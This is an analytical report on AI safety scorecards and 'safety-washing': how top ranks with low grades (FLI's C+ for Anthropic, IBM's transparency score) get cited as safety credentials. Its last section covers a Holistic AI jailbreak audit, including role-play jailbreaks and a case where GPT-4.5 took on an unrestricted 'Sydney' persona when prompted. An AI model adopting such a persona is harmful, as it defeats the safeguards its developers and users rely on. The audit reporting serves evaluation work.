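# Top-ranked but low-graded: AI safety scorecards as credentials

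## What a safety grade says, and what safety-washing is

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison of AI developers' safety or transparency practices, using grades, percentages or ranks. Organisations outside the industry have issued them since 2023. Most focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The top-ranked company usually gets a middling or poor mark.

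A developer can therefore cite its first place as a credential, a reason to trust it, and leave out its grade. An investor, lawmaker or customer who has already chosen that developer can do the same. Safety-washing is the broader practice of presenting an activity, product or company as safer than the evidence shows. The term is modeled on greenwashing, which means overstating environmental benefits. How often people do this with scorecards is a question of fact, and actual cases are stronger evidence than situations where someone could easily have done it.

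### Grades, ranks and thresholds

The main scorecards are these:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has letter grades for nine developers from a panel of seven outside experts; the leader, Anthropic, got a C+.
- SaferAI, a research nonprofit, puts a percentage on each developer's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear.
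- AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what developers do to avert catastrophic risks.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much developers disclose about their models.

An absolute grade measures a company against a fixed standard, regardless of how other companies perform. In an assessment published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, fifteen researchers compared companies' safety policies with 42 best practices from a British government document. A policy earned two points for each practice it met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, for a maximum of 84. A company needed 90% of that for an A, and anything under 50% was an F. These rules made it possible for every company to earn an A or for every company to fail.

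A relative ranking is a company's place among those compared. It doesn't show what level any of them reached. "Best in class" is also a relative ranking, since it means the highest-placed member of a group, whether or not that member is good enough.

The adequacy threshold is the level of safety practice that would be sufficient for the risk. Even an absolute grade does not identify that level, because its fixed standard may be lower or higher than the risk requires. If a company met all 42 practices on the government's list, someone would still have to show that those practices were sufficient.

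Most scorecards do not specify which grade is good enough. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers grading scales with absolute standards and calls an F a failing grade, but its two-page summary does not specify a sufficient grade. SaferAI came closer in an earlier version of its ratings. The post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* defines "strong" risk management as more than 4 points out of 5 and rates every company far below that.

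### Why the best company may not be good enough

Company *x* has score *s(x)* and is adequate if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the adequacy threshold. Company *b* is the best in a group if *s(b)* ≥ *s(x)* for every *x* in the group. Being the best does not depend on *t*, so *b* can be the best company and still be inadequate, which happens when *s(b)* < *t*.

Take three invented companies and two possible thresholds.

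| Company | Score (of 100) | Rank | Adequate if *t* = 60? | Adequate if *t* = 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Birch | 47 | 2 | No | No |
| Cedar | 30 | 3 | No | No |

Alder ranks first for safety whichever threshold is right, so a reader who knows only its rank cannot tell whether Alder is safe enough or whether no company is. If every company scored 25 points lower, the ranking would not change, but Alder would have 37 points and fail under both thresholds.

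The inference holds if we add the premise that at least one company in the group is adequate, since the best company scores at least as high as that one. Shoppers often assume something similar. Someone who buys the top-rated washing machine assumes that most washing machines on sale will not catch fire, and is usually right. But people disagree about whether any frontier AI developer is adequate.

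A ranking is still useful to a buyer who must choose one of the three companies. The table shows that Alder is the best choice, provided that the scores measure what the buyer cares about. But the ranking alone doesn't help a buyer decide whether to use any of them.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18%. The paper also scored an imaginary company that matched the highest score any of the twelve had reached on each criterion. That company got only 51% overall. It did well on governance (75%) but badly on risk analysis and evaluation (28%), where a company should define how much risk it will accept and which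 measurements would show that it has reached that limit.

The leader's score of 34% is decent evidence of a shortfall in its risk management, though it doesn't prove or measure one. The score is low on a scale where 25% stands for "partially addressed" and 50% for "moderately addressed", and Stelling and colleagues write that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. But they set no pass mark, describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

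Stelling and colleagues also found the same reasoning in some of the frameworks. Several companies measure their own models' risk relative to what competitors have released, which the researchers warn could let standards weaken across the industry together. A ranking would not show this decline if every company's standards fell by about the same amount.

### Where the word comes from

Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a July post on the internet forum LessWrong. He compared it to greenwashing, using the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned that his source might be slanted. He expected something similar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because growing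 money and attention would give more people a reason to present their projects as more helpful than they were. He already saw a case in a new company that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He allowed that greenwashing often does some good and that some people who engage in it are sincere.

A second post, *Beware safety-washing* (January 2023), defines the term as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that a company gives safety a high priority, when this is not the case. For example, a company might feature its safety team in the press but give the team little power. According to the post, safety-washing makes the public lose track of what matters, leads people to work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, makes everyone relax too early, and gives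 companies less reason to do expensive safety work once they can get approval without it. Its suggested remedies include outside standards and external validation, though it warns that companies might game them. A scorecard is one such remedy, but it becomes a tool for safety-washing when a company cites its rank as proof of safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) then gave the word a more technical meaning in *Safetywashing*, using it for capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. To test how easily this could happen, they took the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weighting that spread the models furthest apart. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' benchmark scores. They then checked how closely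 the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

For MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation with general capability was 78.7%. By comparison, two capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat only figures below 40% as low. MT-Bench is supposed to measure alignment, but it is not clearly distinct from a measure of general capability. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues show that this is possible with many safety benchmarks, though a correlation cannot show that a particular developer has done it.

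*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, gave the term a third meaning. It uses the term to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate language models' safety, so a model looks safer in tests than it is in use. This can happen even if nobody misleads anyone, because the fault lies in the tests. The abstract introduces the term as new, although it had appeared in Scholl's post four years earlier.

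For scorecards, the relevant sense of safety-washing is the one from the forum posts, which concerns public claims. The technical senses also matter when a scorecard uses benchmark results as evidence, because it then has their faults too. The Future of Life Institute uses results from several safety benchmarks in one of its six domains, and it cautions that benchmarks probably understate the scope of harm.

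### Four questions to ask of a cited grade

Four questions separate fair use of a scorecard from safety-washing. They are a working test for reading such claims and have no legal standing.

1. **Is the statement true?** The company must have received that grade or rank, from that rater, in that edition.
2. **Does it leave out the level?** "First of three" and "first of three, with 62 out of 100" can leave a reader with very different impressions.
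3. **Does it stretch what the rater measured?** A first place for disclosure is not a first place for safety, and a good written policy is not a safe model.
4. **Does it imply adequacy?** The wording may do this, or the setting may, as when a rank appears in answer to a customer's question about whether a product is safe to use.

AI safety ratings measure less than their titles suggest. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies' safety frameworks contain certain commitments, but not whether the promised processes are any good or whether companies follow them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies mainly on public information, and the institute cannot independently verify what companies report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the Index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

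Company rankings also depend on what raters measure. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their own focus on written commitments, whereas other raters also count things like safety research. A company rated on several scorecards can quote the most favorable one without saying anything false.

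Suppose Alder earned its 62 for its published safety policies. "Alder ranked first of three companies, with 62 out of 100, for its published safety policies" is an honest citation. It passes all four questions and lets readers judge what 62 is worth. "Alder ranked first in an independent safety assessment" is true, but it omits the score and what was assessed. In an advertisement this omission is misleading, because many readers will take first place to mean that Alder is safe. "Independent experts have confirmed that Alder's models are safe" is false, because no expert confirmed this. "Experts rate Alder's models the safest" is a borderline case. It applies a real result about policies to models, and most people who knew the scorecard would call it false.

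An honest citation can give both a company's rank and its grade in one sentence, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) did when it reported that Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index but received only a C+ overall.

None of the four questions is about motive. *Beware safety-washing* repeats a Forbes article's classification of misleading behavior, which ranges from ignorance to good intentions that slipped, deliberate spin, and outright lying. These differences matter for blame, but they are hard to establish from outside, and a reader who took a rank for proof of safety is equally misinformed in each case. Some omissions are also innocent in context, because a headline has room for little more than the rank, and the grade may appear in the next line.

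### When nobody agrees on what is adequate

Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions or look at how a farm keeps its hens, but no comparable measurement shows that a developer is approaching AI safety the wrong way. Experts disagree about which risks matter most and about how much precaution would be enough. Ren and colleagues themselves call the field poorly defined and inconsistently measured. Critics can therefore use the word against anyone who has a different view of safety. For example, a team that works on bias or medical errors because it finds the catastrophic scenarios implausible is not pretending to do safety work, though a critic with other priorities might say it is.

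The objection is a good one, but it applies only to the fourth question, which depends on a threshold for adequate safety. (Environmental claims can be hard to settle too; people still argue about what counts as humane farming.) Readers can use the scorecard itself to check whether a statement is true, whether it gives the level and whether it matches what the rater measured. On the fourth question, the lack of an agreed threshold hurts the company as much as its critic, because if nobody knows what level is sufficient, nobody can justifiably imply that a company has reached it. Such a claim is unsupported, which is a weaker criticism than calling it false.

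First place does not establish that a company is safe, and the same caution applies to people who quote a low grade against one. A C+ or a 34% on a demanding scale does not establish that a company is unsafe unless someone can also say where the threshold lies and why.

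## The AI Safety Index: first place with a C+

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, and the institute wrote that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Citing Anthropic's rank without its grade omits that judgment.

### How the reviewers reached their grades

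The institute picked the companies mainly for the capability of their models, starting from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as of April 11, 2026. It also considered which developers were still investing in frontier models and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. It also added Mistral, which was not in the previous edition.

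The institute's staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, each covering one practice or result. The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): how a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- **Current Harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
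- **Safety Frameworks** (4): the quality of the company's published framework.
- **Existential Safety** (4): plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and Accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (10): openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

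Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, such as the reports they release with new models. The staff added press coverage, benchmark results and answers to a 35-question survey.

Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance graded the companies on this evidence. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain within the reviewer's field. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a missing audit as decisive while another gave it little weight. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American school grade scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

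The formula does fix the weight of each domain at one sixth, so the four indicators in Existential Safety together count as much as the ten in Information Sharing. Two of those ten concern the institute itself. One is whether a company completed the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Reviewers may have given these two very little weight, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check this or tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds.

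### What the letters mean

The reviewers' grading sheets describe each letter grade separately for each domain. In five of the domains, the descriptions of B, C and D are roughly as follows.

| Domain | B | C | D | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Robust tests, limited outside review; serious harms well controlled | Partial tests, little outside input; serious harms mostly controlled | Fragmented tests, no outside review; serious harms poorly controlled | C+ |
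| Current Harms | Rare moderate failures; serious harms well controlled | Occasional moderate failures; serious harms mostly controlled | Frequent failures; serious harms poorly controlled | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | Key risks covered, with defined thresholds and oversight | Risks and remedies outlined, thresholds or governance unclear | Vague on risks, remedies and accountability | B- |
| Existential Safety | Clear aims and technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe | General preparedness, few technical or measurable safeguards | Vague or incomplete plans, little technical rigor | D+ |
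| Governance and Accountability | Defined roles and accountability, minor gaps | Basic mechanisms, unclear or unevenly applied | Vague roles, few channels for reporting problems | B |

The B in Existential Safety is the closest the index comes to a threshold for adequacy, because it requires a strategy that is likely to prevent catastrophic risks. No company came within a full letter grade of it. In Risk Assessment and Current Harms, a C means that a company mostly controls serious harms, and whether "mostly" is enough depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for a chatbot to mostly avoid bad medical advice, but it is much harder to accept a model that mostly refuses to help someone make a pathogen.

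Anthropic's overall C+ is an average that no reviewer awarded. The letters being averaged stand for different things, so a reader cannot use the table to look up what the C+ means, as they can for the D+ in existential safety.

In American schools, a C+ suggests a mediocre pass, but the reviewers' comments are harsher than that. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk of losing control of its systems "sensible but entirely inadequate". David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who sat on the panel, says on the Future of Life Institute's results page that companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans is "scandalous".

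### The results

The first three columns of the next table come from the Future of Life Institute. The last two are this report's calculations, which apply two other grading rules to the institute's published results and are explained below.

| Company | Overall score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest letter | Grade of weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
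| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI in the sixth, Risk Assessment. Anthropic's best grade is a B+ for Information Sharing. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic publishes both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions given to a deployed model. Reviewers found Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed but criticized the company for weakening its pledge to pause development.

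In Existential Safety, the reviewers found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit safety strategy. These companies scored above the other six only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. The grading sheets list 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta has nine, Alibaba Cloud four and the remaining companies none. Anthropic therefore earned its D+ mostly for research, since the reviewers thought it had no adequate plan for existential safety.

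The companies share some weaknesses. None ran a human uplift trial on the models the panel assessed. These controlled experiments measure how much an AI model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, the leader in this domain, told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had put it into broad internal use.

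The institute's text and table differ in two places. The text says that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the best grade in the table is a D+, one step lower. The statement is true, but a reader would assume that some company got a C-. The text of the results chapter also gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, which the table lists as a C. These look like editing slips. They matter a little for anyone checking a citation, because OpenAI could claim a C+ and cite the page that says so.

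### What rounding does to the grades

Scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade. The Future of Life Institute describes the numbers on its scale as grade boundaries and does not state a rounding rule, but all nine overall grades fit a rule that a company must reach a letter's number to receive that letter. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) with a score of 2.66, only 0.04 below a B- (2.7). In the Winter 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud likewise received a D- with a score of 0.98, although a D starts at 1.0.

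The institute rounds grades down. If it rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would move up one step. Anthropic would have a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would no longer have failing grades. Rounding down is defensible, and many schools would do the same, but it partly explains two results that people quote against the industry, that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed.

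A grade boundary can also make a tiny change in score look significant. OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025, a C+. In Summer 2026 it scored 2.28, and the institute's table shows a C with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

The drop of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse. Suppose three reviewers graded a domain, the minimum number in the Winter edition. If one of them lowered OpenAI's grade in that domain by one step of 0.3 points, the overall score would fall by 0.3 / (3 × 6), or about 0.017, which is enough to take a score of 2.31 below the boundary. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Any of these changes could have moved the score by a few hundredths even if OpenAI's practices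 had stayed the same.

OpenAI's domain grades are more informative than the arrow. They fell in Risk Assessment (from B to C+), Governance and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety.

### What averaging hides

An average lets a company offset a low grade in one domain with a high grade in another. Anthropic's B+ in Information Sharing is worth 3.3 points and its D+ in Existential Safety is worth 1.3. Their average is 2.3, which is a C+.

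Anthropic would still have come first with a C+ if the reviewers had found that it had no credible strategy at all for the gravest risks in the Index and had all given it zero for Existential Safety. Its D+ in that domain corresponds to a score between 1.3 and 1.7, assuming that the institute rounds domain grades down too. Replacing that score with zero would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by between 0.22 and 0.28 points, to about 2.4, which is still a C+ and still ahead of OpenAI's 2.28.

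Averages can also hide changes in individual grades. Anthropic's overall score changed by only 0.01 between the Winter and Summer editions, but its grade changed in every domain. It rose in four and fell in Risk Assessment (from B to C+) and Information Sharing (from A- to B+).

Grading each company by its weakest domain would remove the trade-off. Anthropic and OpenAI would then each get a D+ overall, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. The argument for this rule is that some safety measures cannot substitute for others. For example, publishing system prompts will not undo the damage if a company loses control of a powerful system.

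However, the rule gives Meta and Mistral the same F even though Meta's score is four times as high, and it gives a company no credit for improving anything except its worst domain. It also puts a lot of weight on Existential Safety, the domain that depends most on judgment. That domain concerns systems that do not exist yet, and experts disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Without it, Anthropic's average over the other five domains would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-.

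The same expert judgments can therefore give Anthropic anything from a D+ to a B-, depending on how one combines them. Anthropic ranks first under every one of these rules, though it ties with OpenAI under the weakest-domain rule. First place is attractive as a credential partly because it is the most stable result in the Index, but a customer can learn less from it about the level of safety than from any other result.

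### Rank and grade in headlines

Many people will see only a headline about the Index. The five below come from the Future of Life Institute's own results page and two news articles. They are examples of how the Index can be presented, and are far too few to show how the press usually covers it.

| Headline | Source | Gives a rank? | Gives a level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind stay on top" | Future of Life Institute | Yes | No |
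| "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" | Future of Life Institute | Only the direction of change | No |
| "Inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one" | Future of Life Institute | No | Yes, in words |
| "No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index" | eWeek | No | Yes |
| "AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow" | Axios | No | No |

None of the five headlines gives both the rank and the grade. Someone who read only the first would probably conclude that three companies are doing well. The sentence under it gives Anthropic the highest overall grade but omits the grade itself, though the scorecard is on the same page. Someone who read only eWeek's headline would know that no company did well, but not which one led. A buyer choosing between companies might find that frustrating, but no company could use that headline as a credential.

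The heading about Meta is accurate but can mislead, because a company can rise in a ranking without improving if the companies just above it get worse. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32. But xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

### How companies have dealt with the Index

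The survey is one record of companies' attitudes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the Summer 2026 edition, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. According to the Future of Life Institute, this was the first time xAI had not answered since the Index began. Meta had skipped the survey in Winter 2025, when the institute recommended that it take part.

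Companies have followed some other recommendations or kept related promises. The institute noted in the Winter 2025 edition that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy, and Anthropic had done so by the summer. But the institute also told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that winter to define measurable thresholds for when their safeguards apply, and it repeated the advice to all three seven months later. The advice may have needed repeating because a measurable threshold could one day stop a company from releasing a product, while answering a survey takes little effort.

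The timing doesn't prove that the Index caused any of this. Anthropic may have published its policy for other reasons, and companies faced new laws in California, New York and the European Union in the same period. The institute does write in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That pressure works only on companies that care about their place in the ranking, and those companies also have a reason to advertise it.

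A low-ranked company might object, with some justification, that the Index does not suit developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One indicator covers protections against fine-tuning (further training that can remove a model's safeguards), which a developer can hardly prevent once the model is on other people's computers. The institute's advice is not neutral on open weights either, since in Winter 2025 it told Meta to be more cautious about releasing them. But the reviewers' grading sheets do note that open weights give outside researchers deep access to a model.

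But the objection explains only a small part of a result like Mistral's 0.33. Mistral has not published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and the staff found no public program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its models. A developer can do all three whether or not its weights are open. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high. One reason to ask more of open-weight developers before a release is that they cannot recall a model afterwards.

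### True statements that could mislead

A company could use the Summer 2026 Index to make several flattering claims. The three below are invented examples, each worded to be true.

The claim *"Anthropic ranks first among nine leading AI companies in an independent safety index"* leaves out the C+. If a customer has asked whether Claude, Anthropic's model, is safe to deploy, answering with this claim also implies an adequacy that the institute explicitly denies.

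OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment, the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in the domain behind the claim *"Independent experts rank OpenAI first for risk assessment."* The grade covers how the company tests its models, and thorough testing can show that a model is dangerous.

The claim *"Alibaba's Qwen model achieved the top score on a Stanford safety benchmark"* is the best example of how much safer a company can look by choosing its measure. The grading sheets include results from HELM Safety, a set of five Stanford tests of such things as refusing harmful requests and avoiding social bias. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average of the eight companies with a result, at 0.98 out of 1, ahead of OpenAI's at 0.97 and Anthropic's at 0.96. But the Index gave Alibaba Cloud a D- overall and an F for Risk Assessment, and the company has no published safety framework.

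The panel was aware of this kind of marketing. In its findings on Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute mentions a "safety-washing" critique of companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The passage doesn't name a company or cite an advertisement, so it is an opinion about the industry rather than a documented case. The critique also applies to the Index's own ranking, because on the largest risks first place earned a D+ and last place an F.

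## Rankings in product publicity: IBM Granite and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

IBM sells its Granite language models mainly to businesses, and since 2024 it has cited their place in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in its publicity. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company reports its latest score and openly writes that Granite now has "further credentials to back up the sales pitch".

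IBM scored 95 out of 100, so it had no low grade to hide. But it earned the points for openness, and may have been wrong to cite them as evidence of something broader.

### What the index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies on 100 indicators, each a question about what a company has disclosed. Thirty-four cover the resources that went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Each satisfactory answer earns one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing its safety tests.

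Companies earn points for disclosing facts, whatever those facts are. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) records that IBM earned the 2024 edition's point for data size by answering "2.5 trillion tokens" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). In 2025, one indicator gave a point to companies that tested their model's risks before release and published the results. IBM reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, including deception and violence, on a scale where higher is better. It would have earned the same point with scores of 0.30. A company can also get a point for information it doesn't have, if it says so and names the supplier that does.

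This is a sensible design for a transparency index, because companies would have less reason to publish bad results if doing so lowered their scores. It also means that an unsafe model can get a very high score.

The researchers asked each company to write its own report. They compiled reports for six important developers that did not, using public sources and help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and the average rose by almost ten points at this stage.

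### IBM's 95 points

| Edition | Companies scored | Wrote their own report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None; researchers gathered the evidence | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted (74%) | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted (30%) | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025, and Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the original hundred unchanged. The mix of companies changed too, and those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. But some of the decline is real. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

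The fall in participation is easier to interpret. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company told the researchers it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. "First of 13" therefore means first among the companies that took part or that Stanford chose to assess without their participation.

IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 under the stricter questions, while most other companies' scores fell. That put it 23 points ahead of the next company, Writer, which also sells to businesses. IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model and made six disclosures that no other company made. It missed five points, two of which no company earned.

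Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and the tests. Almost every IBM answer also follows the format of sample answers Stanford supplied. This was fair, since the answers still had to contain the information, but the score partly reflects how carefully IBM filled in the form.

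The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with several of the companies it scores, including IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the results. Google's score of 41 points somewhat supports this, because a partnership evidently did not guarantee a high score.

This ranking does not match the safety rankings. Anthropic, which came first in the AI Safety Index, scored 46 points here, less than half of IBM's total. The AI Safety Index does not cover IBM, so a customer cannot use it to check whether the most open of these companies is also one of the safer ones.

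Companies' positions in the index also change. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

### From "transparent" to "responsible"

IBM's earliest claim is also one of its most careful. In 2024 it placed a sponsored article, *IBM's Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*, on GovTech, a site for public-sector readers. The headline matches what Stanford measured, and the article reports that Granite scored 64% and that only three models scored higher. It omits the average score, 58, and the best, 85. Safety appears in the article as a motive for openness rather than a result, in a description of IBM's commitment to transparency so that AI will affect people "as safely and equitably as possible".

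IBM's publicity then gave Granite's rank without its score. A product page listed Granite as "Ranked top 5 in Stanford Transparency Index". *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, likewise cites a "top five rank", which fits the 2024 result, but omits the 64% score. Both writers work for IBM, and Leist was one of the company's contacts with the Stanford team for the 2025 index. They also write that Granite outperformed nearly all major developers, which is fair, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower in 2024.

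Gauthier and Leist then go further, writing that openness, transparency and certified governance together give businesses "greater confidence in adopting Granite for their most critical workloads". The certificate is for ISO 42001, an international standard for the policies, practices and safeguards an organization uses to manage AI. The certification firm Schellman audited IBM and found no failures to meet the standard. Even together with the transparency credential, which concerns what IBM discloses, the certificate does not establish that Granite is reliable enough for a hospital's or a bank's most critical work.

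After the 2025 result, IBM included the score in its publicity again and made a broader claim than before. IBM Research's article gives the score and the 23-point lead, and says that the index is about transparency. But its headline calls Granite "a leader in responsible AI", and it ends by saying of the models that "Enterprises can depend on them, whatever their business needs".

IBM can reasonably defend the headline. Most people would count transparency as part of responsible AI, and the article also describes other work, such as filtering pirated material out of the training data and hiring outsiders to attack the models. That work may well justify the word "responsible", but the evidence for it is IBM's own account. The outside evidence at the top of the article covers only disclosure. Nothing in the article supports the closing line, because no index or certificate could show that a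 model suits every business need.

Two other uses are milder. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* displays the top ranking under the words "Industry-leading transparency", which is accurate, but the page's title may lead visitors to take the ranking as a fact about safety. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* announces new disclosures for Granite 4.0 and says that the Granite models hold first place in the index. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the score was for Granite 3.3. IBM may be just as open about Granite 4.0, but Stanford had not scored it.

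Other companies stretched the result further. Nemko Digital, an IBM partner that sells AI governance services, wrote that IBM had to demonstrate "a high degree of governance and control" to become this transparent. This is partly right, because a company needs good records to list its data sources, but keeping records is different from controlling how a model behaves. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline *IBM Granite Tops Stanford AI Transparency Index*, which IBM did not write, is wrong because the article describes the 2024 edition, in which IBM came fourth.

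In IBM's favor, anyone can read the disclosures behind its score. A customer who doubts that Granite is safe can look up the risk tests and judge the numbers. Few credentials in this field come with that much evidence.

### The audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In March 2025, Fortune journalist Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* that the model, which Anthropic had released the week before, had received a perfect score. The full headline attributes the security claim to "an independent audit". The auditor was Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for testing and managing AI models.

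Holistic AI ran the audit on its own platform and ended its report by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration. The audit was probably independent of Anthropic, since neither Holistic AI nor Fortune reports that Anthropic commissioned or paid for it. But Holistic AI stood to gain publicity from a striking result about a famous new model, and it later reposted Fortune's headline above an advertisement for its product.

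The audit used 237 prompts. Thirty-seven were jailbreaks, attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, for instance by telling it to play a character who has none. The other 200 tested how the model handled sensitive topics. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025), reporting on the same company's test of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 two weeks later, describes those 200 as 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. Software classified each response as safe or unsafe, and people checked the results.

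The first two columns of figures below come from Holistic AI's report and *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* (2025). The last column is the number of unsafe responses minus the number of failed jailbreaks, assuming the 237 prompts include the 37 jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted (of 37) | Unsafe responses (of 237) | Unsafe responses to the other 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 0 | 0 |
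| GPT-4.5 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 27 | 2 |
| Grok-3 | 1 | No result | No result |

Claude's lead was small. It tied with o1 on jailbreaks and beat it by five responses on other prompts. If two models are equally likely to fail, five failures will all come from the same model about one time in sixteen. GPT-4.5 finished one response behind Claude. According to Axios, its one failure came when a prompt told it to become an unrestricted model named Sydney, and it replied that it was Sydney and asked what was on the user's mind.

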